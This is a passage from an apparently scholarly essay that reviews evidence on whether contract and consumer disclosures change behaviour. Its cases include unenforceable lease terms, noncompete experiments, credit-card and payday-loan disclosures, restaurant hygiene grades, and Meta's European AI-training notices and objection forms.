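For AI training, the more serious difficulty is that the proposal depends on what people expect. Once most members of a platform assume that it trains on their posts, the platform could leave the term out of the box even if most of them disliked it. Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants thought they had authorised practices they found creepy, which suggests that low expectations could easily excuse a company. The proposal suits replica licences better. An actor hired for one film probably doesn't expect the studio to use a copy of their voice in others, so a clause allowing it would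 have to go in the box. California's section 927 has no such requirement.

### People who are paid to read

Almost everyone in these experiments knew they were taking part in a study. Méndez and Such paid people £2.25 for 18 minutes, made them wait 90 seconds before they could go on, and let them look up the answers. They still discarded 143 of 597 complete responses because people failed attention checks or seemed to answer at random. Discarding these responses is good practice for comparing formats, but it removes the people who most resemble ordinary users.

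Experiments with paid panels are therefore better at showing that a notice fails than at showing that it will work. If people who had to look at a redesigned notice learned nothing from it, people who are free to skip it are unlikely to learn much. A gain among paid readers has to be multiplied by the share of people who would read without pay. If only the 26% who opened NameDrop's policy looked at the privacy label, its 2.5-point advantage would shrink to less than 0.7 points across all users. Even that estimate is generous, because NameDrop's users were also taking part in a study. At the reading rates that Bakos and colleagues found among software shoppers, the gain would be close to zero.

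A more engaging format might also persuade more people to start reading. The scrolling story's high ratings make that plausible, but Méndez and Such couldn't test it because everyone in their study had to look at the notice.

In other respects, panels may make people look more careless than they are. Ofcom's researchers point out that their participants had little reason to finish signing up, whereas a real platform offers friends and content. The difference from real life is even greater for a voice actor reading a replica licence, who may lose the job by refusing and future work by agreeing, and none of these experiments put anyone in that position.

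A platform could get much better evidence on training notices by sending different versions to randomly chosen members, comparing how many opt out, and asking a sample from each group what they think the setting does.

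## Experiments on contract terms the law will not enforce

Most people in the reading experiments paid too little attention to terms that would have bound them. But people who do read a void clause may obey it, because it looks like any other clause and few people know which terms a court would refuse to apply. Researchers have tested how much such clauses affect tenants and workers, and how much of the effect disappears when someone tells these people the clauses are unenforceable.

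### Leases that misstate the law

Furth-Matzkin (2017), in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, compared 70 leases from the Boston area with Massachusetts law. Fifty-one (73%) had at least one unenforceable clause, and most of the rights that the law gives tenants appeared in none of the leases. The sample is small, but Hoffman and Strezhnev (2022), in *Leases as Forms*, found that about 170,000 leases from Philadelphia eviction cases were also highly likely to contain unenforceable terms. These terms were more common in leases for expensive homes in richer, whiter parts of the city.

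Landlords risk little by writing unenforceable clauses into a lease. According to *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, a court that rejects such a clause will usually leave the rest of the lease in force, and the law does not typically penalise the drafter.

A lease clause that tenants skip at signing can still mislead them later, because tenants often turn to the lease when a problem comes up. In Furth-Matzkin's survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had had a problem with their rental said it had led them to look at the lease.

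Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested what tenants learn from leases with unenforceable terms. In the first of three online experiments, 397 Massachusetts residents imagined renting a flat in Boston and signed one of three leases that differed in one term. One lease accepted the landlord's liability for damage caused by negligence. Another disclaimed that liability, which Massachusetts law does not allow. The third had a clause about keys and locks instead. Participants then imagined that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair. Under Massachusetts law, the landlord has to pay whichever lease the tenant signed.

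Of those with the void disclaimer, 23% would have paid for the repair without contacting the landlord, compared with 16% for the silent lease and 2% for the accurate one. With about 130 people in each group, the difference between 23% and 16% could easily be chance. Both figures are much higher than the 2% for the accurate lease, which suggests that tenants give up a lot simply because they don't know the law, a problem that striking out a void clause would not fix.

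The second experiment measured beliefs and found that the void clause misled people more than a silent lease did. Furth-Matzkin offered 105 people a $2 bonus for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay, and let them search the web. Only 32% of those with the void clause thought the landlord was liable, against 72% with the silent lease and 89% with the accurate one. The void clause also discouraged people from checking, with 57% of its readers searching online compared with 91% of those with the silent lease. Even among the void clause's readers who searched, barely half answered correctly. People chose whether to search, so this doesn't show how much searching helps.

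In the third experiment, some of the 405 participants read a short statement that the law makes the landlord responsible for repairs and that no lease can disclaim liability for negligence. The others read only their lease.

| Lease | Would pay for the repair: lease only | Would pay: lease and law | Expects to win in court: lease only | Expects to win: lease and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts liability | 3% | 2% | 75% | 88% |
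| Silent | 13% | 3% | 52% | 82% |
| Void disclaimer | 22% | 5% | 25% | 74% |

The statement nearly eliminated the difference between the leases in how many people would pay. Among people who read the void clause, it also raised the share who would probably sue the landlord from 35% to 53%. These people were still a little less confident of winning than those who read the accurate lease, though that difference may be due to chance.

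These were ideal conditions for a notice. Participants read a short, correct explanation of their exact problem just after learning of it, and they had no real landlord to annoy. Furth-Matzkin warns that tenants outside a survey may not take in the same information, and may fear losing a good relationship with the landlord or having to move.

In another experiment, Wilkinson-Ryan (2017), in *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, asked participants to assume that a clause had questionable legal grounds. They still reported little willingness to go to court when the clause was in their contract. "Questionable" is weaker than "void", which may partly explain why Furth-Matzkin's statement did better. Wilkinson-Ryan also found that disclosing harsh terms in advance did not change what consumers chose, but made them assume later that the terms were enforceable. An early notice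 about an unfair term could therefore leave people with the same contract and less inclined to challenge it.

### Workers who believe a void noncompete binds them

Noncompetes offer evidence about real decisions. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often and were more likely to go to firms that didn't compete with their employer. Both patterns held even in states that refuse to enforce the clauses.

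Workers with and without noncompetes searched for jobs and received offers at similar rates, so the difference in how often they move seems to arise when they decide whether to accept. Workers with noncompetes, including those in states that don't enforce them, often cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor. Those who thought a lawsuit or enforcement was likely were more likely to cite it. Employers choose which jobs have noncompetes, so the jobs themselves may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, given the reasons workers gave.

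Most workers don't know the law well enough to base these decisions on it. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable. Daniel Barnhizer, who reviewed a then-forthcoming version for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reported that about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes thought them enforceable, as did about 70% of employees in states that don't. Their beliefs apparently depend very little on their state's law.

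Employers have a reason to let workers keep believing that unenforceable noncompetes bind them. Among workers who had a noncompete and an offer from a competitor, employers reminded 71% of those with an unenforceable clause about it, compared with about a third of comparable workers with enforceable clauses. This mistaken belief also tends to last because employees who hold it search less for jobs at competing firms, which could have corrected them.

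Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment that informed employees about the enforceability of their own noncompetes. The information changed what employees believed and how they expected to behave, but an unenforceable clause still appeared to be a factor in whether to take a new job.

Workers may comply with a term even when they know it is unenforceable. They may dislike breaking a promise or worry about a reputation for disloyalty, and an employer can still send a threatening letter or start a hopeless lawsuit. The experiment measured expected behaviour, so the effect on actual job moves might be larger or smaller.

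### A clause at random in 14,000 job offers

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) randomly assigned which freelance recruiters got a noncompete. They worked with an investment company, Firm A, that already used noncompetes for the freelance recruiters who help it hire. In 2023, Firm A offered 13,851 recruiters a contract at either $25 or $60 an hour. The first task was to review eight résumés, for at most one hour's pay.

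Recruiters had to sign an eight-page agreement, which came in three versions. One had no noncompete clause. In the "hidden" version, the clause was on page seven, its usual place. In the "salient" version, it was on page one with its own signature line, and the job offer email also mentioned it. The clause barred recruiters for six months from any business that competed with Firm A, anywhere in the United States, in fields from finance to publishing. Firm A had agreed with the researchers never to enforce it.

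The signing platform recorded how long people spent on each page. The median recruiter spent about two seconds on page seven, whether or not it contained the clause, and a third of recruiters skipped the page. Recruiters often depend on being free to serve several firms, so they had more reason than most people to look. Among recruiters who spent at least five seconds on that page, those with the clause were about ten percentage points less likely to sign than those without it. Every recruiter who saw the salient version on page one spent at least six seconds on it.

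About 15% fewer recruiters signed with a salient clause than with no clause. The researchers estimate that the clause reduced the number of tasks completed for Firm A by as much as a pay cut of about $12 an hour would have. But the comparison with no clause overstates the effect of salience, because the hidden clause also put off some of the few people who read it. The signing rate was 13.0% with the salient clause and 13.7% with the hidden one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

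Salience had a clearer effect on whether recruiters opened the contract. About 23% opened it when it had no noncompete, and the salient clause cut that share by a third. Many of those it deterred would apparently have opened the contract but not signed it. Only about 1% of recruiters tried to negotiate better pay, and neither version of the clause raised that share overall.

About four weeks after the recruiters had finished, a competitor called Firm B offered them similar work. The clause had no detectable effect on whether they joined, even among those who had signed it on page one. Thirty-three experts had predicted, on average, that 36% of that group would join Firm B, but 69% did.

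About four weeks after Firm B's offers, Firm A wrote to everyone who had worked for it. It reminded them of their duty of confidentiality and, if they had one, their noncompete, and added, "We will monitor your compliance with these requirements." Firm B then repeated its interest to everyone. Afterwards, 39% of recruiters without a noncompete were working for Firm B, compared with 27% of those with a salient clause and 17% of those with a hidden one. Among everyone who got an offer from Firm A, including those who never signed, the salient clause reduced the share working for Firm B by 36% and the hidden one by 52%.

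The best evidence that the letter caused this comes from 314 recruiters who signed without opening page seven. Some had a noncompete and some didn't, but their experience was the same until the letter, and they joined Firm B at similar rates before it. After the letter, 38% of those without the clause were working there, and the rate was 12 percentage points lower for those with it.

Firm A gained little from this. Only about 4% of its recruiters passed any of its confidential résumés to Firm B, and noncompetes had no detectable effect on that share.

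The clause reduced moves about as much for recruiters in states that refuse to enforce noncompetes as for those in other states. This fits the earlier surveys, but the contract specified Florida law and Florida courts, so a recruiter in California had some reason to be unsure which rules would apply.

Three to four months into the six-month restriction, Firm A released everyone early. The researchers randomised whether each recruiter got the release before or after seeing an advertisement for another job with Firm B. Among recruiters with a noncompete who had seen the advertisement, 25% had applied before their release, and 34% after it. Among those who had never had a noncompete, about 42% had applied. After adjusting for timing and the behaviour of those without a noncompete, Cowgill and colleagues estimate that the release raised applications by 6.5 percentage points, or 20%.

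### How an unenforced clause affects decisions

In the model behind the experiment, a worker decides whether to take a job without knowing everything in the contract. Let *w* be the wage and *d* the worker's dislike of the job, written as a negative number. Let *n* be the worker's estimate of the chance that the contract contains the clause, *e* the estimated chance that the employer will make it effective, by threats or in court, and *k* the loss if it does. The worker accepts if

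*w* + *d* − *n* × *e* × *k* ≥ 0.

The clause therefore affects the decision only through *n* × *e* × *k*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blocked move would cost a worker $1,000, and that the worker sees a 20% chance that the contract has a noncompete and a 50% chance that the employer would enforce one. The worker then expects the clause to cost 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $100. If the contract does have the clause and the employer enforces it, the worker loses $1,000, which is $900 more than expected.

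Moving the clause to page one raises *n* to 100%, so the expected cost becomes $500. Some workers now turn the job down, but those who accept can still lose $500 more than they allowed for, so prominence reduces regret without eliminating it. If workers also had accurate beliefs about enforcement, the employer would have to pay more for an effective clause, and nobody who signed would regret it.

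The reminder letter probably changed beliefs about both the clause's existence and its enforcement. Recruiters with a hidden clause learned that it existed and that Firm A cared about it. Those with a salient clause already knew it existed, but until the letter arrived they had joined Firm B as freely as anyone else. The letter must therefore mainly have raised their estimate of enforcement. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that a visible clause attracts signers who don't expect to get caught, which would explain why the letter deterred them less. This is plausible but goes beyond the basic model, in which all workers share the same beliefs about enforcement and differ only in how much they dislike the job.

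A void clause has almost no chance of success in court, and its harm comes from beliefs and threats. An honest notice should help by lowering *e*, but it also tells people that the clause exists. In the example, a worker who never noticed the clause begins with *n* × *e* = 10%. A letter saying "your contract contains a noncompete, and it is void" raises *n* to 100%, so the worker is freer than before only if *e* falls below 10%. Prescott and Starr found that the clause keeps some influence even after people are informed, which is a reason to doubt that every letter would lower *e* that far.

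The calculation is much more favourable if the worker will hear about the clause anyway. Once an employer has sent a reminder, *n* is already 100%, so any fall in *e* helps. Employers often send reminders where the clauses are void, so letters to workers with competing offers would probably do more good than harm, though no experiment has tested this directly.

### Removing a clause or making it prominent

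Lawmakers who dislike a term can ban it or require companies to display it clearly. The field experiment compared these two approaches for the same clause.

| Outcome | No clause | Hidden clause | Salient clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with Firm A | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| Former Firm A recruiters working for Firm B, before the reminder | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| The same, after the reminder | 39% | 17% | 27% |
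| Earnings from both firms, per offer | Baseline | 12% lower | 17% lower |

Making the noncompete clause more prominent did not get recruiters a better deal. Those who signed the salient clause were freer afterwards than those who signed the hidden one, but much less free than recruiters who had no clause. Recruiters were more likely to sign at $60 an hour than at $25, but the higher rate raised signing by about as much with the clause as without it, so those who accepted a noncompete did not earn a higher hourly rate on average than those who signed without one. Cowgill and colleagues set the wages at random, so this doesn't show whether employers who set their own wages would pay more for a clause that workers could see.

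Most of the 17% loss in earnings is pay that recruiters gave up by turning down a job because of a prominent clause. Some of them presumably thought the restriction was not worth it, and if so the notice helped them make a choice they preferred. Recruiters with a hidden clause lost money mainly by turning down Firm B after the reminder, and they had no chance to weigh the clause when they signed. The difference between 12% and 17% may also be chance, and the sums are tiny because each recruiter had at most an hour or so of work from each firm.

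Removing the clause helped recruiters who would have barely looked at it as much as those who would have studied it. Releasing people from the clause later closed only about half the gap in applications between recruiters who had a clause and those who never had one. The rest of the gap may reflect habits formed under the clause, people who missed the letter, or differences between people who accept a noncompete and those who sign a contract without one.

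Making a void clause more prominent is the worst of these options, because people learn about the restriction and are left to believe that it binds them. To prevent this, a notice has to state that the clause is void, and people have to believe the notice.

### The timing and sender of a notice

Wilkinson-Ryan expected people who were shown a term at signing to feel bound by it later. But recruiters who saw a prominent noncompete worked for a competitor as readily as recruiters with no noncompete, until Firm A reminded them of the clause. One reason may be that the prominent clause had already discouraged more cautious people from accepting, whereas disclosure did not change who accepted the terms in Wilkinson-Ryan's experiments.

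In both the lease and the recruiter experiments, information changed behaviour, or intended behaviour, when it arrived close to a decision. Furth-Matzkin's participants read about the law when they had a ruined television to deal with. Firm A reminded recruiters when they had a competing offer, and a message that had made little difference on page one then had a noticeable effect. A notice sent months before anyone needs it may have much less effect. But nobody has compared the same truthful notice at different times, and the reminder differed from the original clause in tone as well as timing.

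The sender probably matters too. Firm A could threaten recruiters with a lawsuit, so it could also remove the threat, and its release letter told recruiters that they were free to work for competitors. A regulator that writes to say a clause is void can't promise that the employer won't sue, complain to a new employer or give a bad reference. That may be why the clause still had some influence in Prescott and Starr's experiment after people were told about the law. But the release letters didn't remove all of the clause's effect either, and the two experiments measured different things, so comparing them can't show that employers' letters work better.

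### What this means for replica clauses

Nobody has run these experiments with performers, but the findings on attention probably carry over in part. California's section 927 and New York's section 5-302 allow the description on which an unrepresented performer's consent rests to appear anywhere in the contract, and the recruiters gave little attention to page seven of theirs. Performers may read more carefully than the recruiters did, because a replica clause concerns their own voice or face and the work they hope to do with it, while a noncompete for an hour of résumé reading is easier to dismiss.

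The model also applies with a small change. An actor signing a contract has to guess whether it includes a replica licence and whether the company will use it, and both guesses make the actor take the possible loss less seriously. Putting the clause on page one would correct only the first guess. An actor who thinks a small company will never make a replica may willingly sign a contract with a prominent clause and regret it when the replica appears.

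Void clauses are likely to have a worse lasting effect on performers, because performers have to do more to escape them. A worker who learns that a noncompete is void can take the new job and wait to see what happens. A replica clause lets the company make a replica, so a performer gains nothing by ignoring it. The performer has to find out that the replica exists, realise that the clause is void, and then complain or sue. This is much closer to the position of the tenant with the ruined television. The evidence that information makes tenants more willing to go to court comes only from what they said they would do.

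Performers may also risk more by complaining than the recruiters did. The recruiters stood to lose a small freelance job, though they did hope for more work. Of those who finished, 97% left their contract with Firm A open, and 26% asked about the next task or said they were ready for it. An actor who challenges a studio over an old contract may worry about every later casting decision in a small industry. If so, a notice could completely change the actor's beliefs and still change very little of what the actor does.

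A studio's letters could have a large effect in either direction. If an actor asks about a replica and the studio replies by quoting a broad clause from an old contract, the reminder experiment suggests that many actors would drop the matter, whether or not the clause is void. A letter giving up the clause would at least remove the fear that the studio will rely on it, which general information about section 927 can't do. AB 2602 would have required companies to send a similar letter, but California's legislature dropped that duty from the bill.

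## What older disclosure rules changed in practice

The experiments on leases and job offers followed people for a few months at most. Lawmakers have required disclosures about loans since the 1960s and later added rules for food and restaurants, so researchers can measure what customers and companies did afterwards. Most of the effects they found are small, and the most famous result did not hold up when researchers reanalyzed the data.

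### Licences that few people opened

Bakos and colleagues tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Because comparing products online takes very little effort, they conclude that the obstacle was reading and understanding the terms rather than finding them.

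Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used similar browsing records and found that making the licence easier to see barely changed how many people read it. The few who did read it were as likely to buy when the terms favoured the seller as when they didn't.

### A disclosure and a limit in the same law

In 2009 the US Congress passed the CARD Act, which limited some credit-card fees and also required a new disclosure about repayment. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), measured the effects of both. They had records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US card-issuing banks. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so they could calculate

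effect = (consumer cards after − before) − (business cards after − before).

This assumes that the two kinds of card would have followed parallel trends without the law, as their fees had done before it.

From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had opted in. From August 2010, it usually could not charge more than $25 for a late payment. The disclosure rule also took effect in February, requiring monthly statements to show how long it would take and how much it would cost to clear the balance through minimum payments, and the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months.

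| | Limits on fees | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour or cost | Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year | Accounts paying about the 36-month amount rose from 5.3% by 0.4 points |
| Saving per account per year | $22.58 | At most about 10 cents |
| Saving per year across the US | $11.9 billion | At most $57 million |

The fee limits saved customers at least 200 times as much as the disclosure did. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fee limit changes what every affected customer pays, while a disclosure helps only the customers whose decisions it changes. But lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether to restrict a contract term or require a notice about it.

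The disclosure may have failed at several steps. Many banks put it only on the monthly statement, which online customers rarely open. Before the law, about 35% of accounts with a balance were on course to take more than 38 months to clear it. Even if all the accounts that switched to the 36-month amount came from that group, they made up only about one in ninety of its accounts. Some customers who switched may have been paying more before and taken the printed amount as a recommendation, but the data are too noisy to tell. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier experiments with similar information found larger effects.

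Critics had predicted that banks would recover the lost fees by raising interest or lending less. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either, although they could not rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of the lost fees through interest charges. They argue that customers had overlooked many of the fees. If customers judged a card by its full cost, a bank that lost one fee could raise another price by the same amount without losing customers. Customers who never noticed the fee would see only the price rise, and some would leave. The inattention that weakens a disclosure can therefore make a direct limit on fees more effective. A laboratory test of the disclosure could not have shown this, because it depends on how banks respond.

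This kind of field evidence also has a weakness, since laws often change several things at once. For example, lower fees might affect how much people repay. Agarwal and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for payments close to the 36-month amount, which customers had little other reason to choose. The effects of the fee rules are harder to separate. Fees for exceeding the limit fell almost to zero as soon as customers had to opt in, but the law began limiting them to one per billing cycle on the same day.

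### Simple figures on envelopes and menus

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, and borrowers often renew it for another fee. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested several messages with a national chain of payday lenders. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, describes the design in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*. Over 12 days, staff invited every customer at 77 randomly chosen shops to take part, and 1,441 agreed. The shops gave them their loans in specially printed envelopes. The message varied by day, and a quarter of participants served as a comparison group, according to J-PAL.

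One message, on the envelope holding a payday loan, added up the dollar fees a borrower pays by renewing the loan repeatedly. Bertrand and Morse found that it reduced payday borrowing by 11% over the next four months. Borrowers presumably already knew the fee for one loan, so the message helped them understand the total by doing the addition for them. They received it with the loan, so it could affect only later borrowing.

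That is a good result for a printed envelope, though most of the borrowing continued. The main reservation in *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post about the trial, is that the lenders did not change their behaviour. If a law required the message, lenders would have a reason to distract from it or explain it away. The participants had also agreed to answer a survey, which may have made them more attentive than other borrowers.

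Researchers have studied calorie labels far more often and found smaller effects. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*. Cochrane, the health-research organisation that published the review, reports in *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* that it covered 25 studies and found that labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8% on average. Healthcare Management's *Calorie labelling leads to 'modest reductions' in food selection and consumption* reports that the studies had more than 10,000 participants and that the reduction equals 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, or about two almonds.

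The 6% fall that Bubb reported at Starbucks is more than three times this average, so it overstates what labels usually do. Clarke and colleagues still think small reductions could matter, which is reasonable for something people do several times a day. Their search ended in August 2021, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that the review leaves out a number of recent studies.

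Calorie labels on menus are easy to notice and understand, but they seem not to change what most diners order, apparently because people still prefer the meal they were already planning to get.

### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and by 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%.

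Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, a figure that Bubb and other writers on disclosure have debated. The finding had a large influence on policy. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since then, and that officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

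Ho and colleagues collected many more years of data and concluded that Jin and Leslie's finding doesn't hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that had no such outbreak.

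Orange County, next to Los Angeles, shows the problem. It did not grade restaurants. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 12.0 in Orange County. The formula from the credit-card study gives

(16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3) = +4.4,

which would mean that grades made things worse. One county and one year can't establish that, but the choice of comparison clearly matters a great deal. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading rules at the time, it produced about the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

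In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California is not significant, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have had effects beyond the county. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho 2019) answers that illness fell at once across all 55,000 square miles of southern California, although inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone. Handan-Nader and Ho have the better argument. Grades probably did not reduce illness in Los Angeles, which would answer Bubb's question of why they had worked there but not in San Diego or New York.

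Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue results, so there is still good evidence that diners used the cards. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now much weaker. Inspection scores rose, but inspectors may have become more generous once a low grade could cost a restaurant money, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to rule this out. A television exposé of dirty kitchens also appeared two months before grading began, and the county changed its scoring rules two months after, though Jin and Leslie adjusted for the new rules.

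A later project in San Francisco posted the city's restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp, a website where people look for restaurants. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. An alert shown only for the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. This suggests that some restaurants responded, though a better inspection score is not direct evidence of fewer illnesses.

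### Conditions for success

The disclosures that changed behaviour have several features in common.

| Disclosure | One simple figure | Shown at the moment of choice | Easy alternative | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | No | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody opened it |
| Credit-card repayment amount | Yes | Only if the customer opens the statement | No, because it means paying more now | 0.4 points more accounts paid it |
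| Payday fee total | Yes | Shortly before the next loan | For some borrowers | 11% less borrowing |
| Calorie label | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.8% fewer calories |
| Restaurant grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.7% more revenue for an A |

Two further conditions for a notice to work don't fit in the table. One is that people already care about its subject. This probably explains why diners responded to hygiene grades but barely to calorie counts, since few people want to eat in a dirty restaurant but many want high-calorie food. However, whenever a notice works, it is easy to conclude afterwards that people must have cared. The other condition is pressure on the seller to improve, which can replace some of the other conditions because improvements also help people who never looked at the notice.

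Five cases can't show how much each condition matters. The Yelp alert comes closest to a test, because it made information already on the site harder to miss. Calorie labels show that a notice can have every feature in the table and still have little effect.

An AI training notice mainly gives a yes or no, which is simpler than a software licence. But LinkedIn members also need to know what the training might do to them, and LinkedIn's notice has no grade or similar measure to summarise that. A replica licence could give a few useful figures, such as the number of years, the number of productions and the fee for each use. California and New York instead ask for a reasonably specific description, which a company can write as a long paragraph.

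LinkedIn announced its AI training plan weeks before training began, but members decide what to share each time they post. A one-line notice next to the "post" button would be more like a grade in a restaurant window, which people see while deciding whether to eat there, though members would probably soon stop noticing it. Replica licences are better timed because performers receive the contract while deciding whether to take the job, but they may still not read the clause.

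Performers have a stake in who can use their voice or face, while platform members are more divided about AI training.

The strongest point of LinkedIn's notice is that it comes with an easy alternative. A member can turn off the AI training setting and keep using the service, which is easier than finding another restaurant. A performer is closer to the cardholder who can't afford a larger payment, because refusing may mean losing the job. The illustrator has no ready-made setting like LinkedIn's to turn off.

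Restaurant hygiene grades put pressure on restaurants, which lost money when diners saw a C and went elsewhere. Training notices and replica licences put much less pressure on companies, since members who opt out of training usually keep using the service and people outside a licence agreement seldom see it. Restaurant grades also depended on inspectors who visited every kitchen and scored it by a common standard, and a company's own notice can't provide either the inspection or the standard.

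A training notice with a simple switch is therefore more likely than a credit-card statement to change what people do, if they see it. Replica licences meet the conditions on timing and interest but not the one on alternatives, and describing the licences more clearly would not fix that.

The credit-card comparison suggests limiting replica clauses directly, for example by capping the number of years a licence can last. Studios might respond by paying less. If performers overlook replica clauses as cardholders overlooked fees, cutting pay would be risky for a studio, because performers would notice the lower pay but not the better clause. But a studio with a hundred applicants for each part may be able to cut pay anyway, and an actor whose agent has already negotiated a good price for a long licence could lose from a cap. A ban on AI training would divide people more than a limit on card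 fees, since hardly any cardholder wants higher fees but some users don't mind a platform using their posts.

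## Surveys and audits of AI training notices and opt-outs

A survey of users within a few months after Meta's notices in Europe gives a rough idea of how many people unwilling to have their data used for AI training such notices fail to help.

### Meta's notices in Europe

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator, the DPC, that it planned to train language models on adults' public posts in Europe. It began notifying users but paused the plan that June after the regulator raised concerns. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, Meta said that it had sent more than two billion notifications and emails and that users could reach the objection form in three clicks.

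In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training AI on adults' public posts and comments, according to Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025). Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy* reported that the company promised to notify users in the app and by email, with a clear opt-out link, and to honour objections it had already received. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) described the company's approach as more transparent than that of many competitors.

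The privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 73% had heard of Meta's plan to use their data for AI. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Many of the others who knew of the plan probably heard about it from the news or friends. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way, while 66% did not and 27% did not care.

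Recall rose with age. Of respondents aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Meta trains only on adults' posts, so respondents under 18 may never have received a notice, but that can't explain such a large gap.

noyb had an interest in these results. It had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, and its legal argument was stronger if users neither expected nor wanted the training. A polling firm did the survey, which makes the figures more credible but doesn't settle whether another client would have chosen the same questions. "Do you want this?" is also an easy question to answer with no, since users gain nothing obvious from the training and refusing in a survey takes no effort.

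Recall is also a poor measure of how many people saw the notices. noyb concludes that Meta made sure fewer than half of its users saw the warnings, but people forget notifications they have seen, especially ones they swiped away weeks earlier. The survey shows that the notices left little impression, but not how many people opened them.

noyb also estimates that 68.5 million EU users never heard of the plan. That is 25% of the 274 million users it counts, and applying the survey's own 27% would give 74 million. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the rest of the EU resembles Germany, where a consumer organisation took Meta to court over the plan. Users in countries with less publicity may well have known less.

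The survey did not ask whether people had objected, and there seems to be no public count of objections. That count is the most important missing figure, because objecting was the only action Meta's notice offered people.

Objecting to Meta's AI training was fairly easy. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explained that users could object in the apps or through online forms without giving reasons, and that Meta would confirm the objection. RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a German university's advice page, adds that Facebook and Instagram had separate forms. The deadline mattered more than the forms. According to the RPTU page, training began on 27 May 2025, and anyone who objected after 26 May could protect only what they posted from then on, not their older posts.

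*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes two Instagram users who filled in the objection form in autumn 2026 and received emails approving their objections. The form asked them to explain why they objected. Cole, whose accounts are American, could see the option only by connecting through London, and then got an error page with a notice that the form was available only in certain regions.

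Users remain unsure what effect an objection has even after it is approved. *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (Digi.no, 2026) reports that Norway's data protection authority accepts that users can opt out of Meta's AI training but considers it almost impossible to be sure the opt-out works.

### What the notices did for Meta

The notices helped Meta defend legitimate interest as its legal ground for the training. In 2025 a court in Cologne sided with Meta against the German consumer organisation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court counted it as a safeguard that users had the right to object before training began. The court also held that users could expect Meta to train on anything they posted from 26 June 2024.

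Neither point depends on how many people read the notice or used the form. noyb commissioned its survey partly to challenge the second point, arguing that the 27% who had never heard of the plan could not have expected it. This argument is strong if the legal test is what users did expect, but much weaker if the test is what they could have expected. Meta could also point out that 73% of users in the same survey had heard of the plan.

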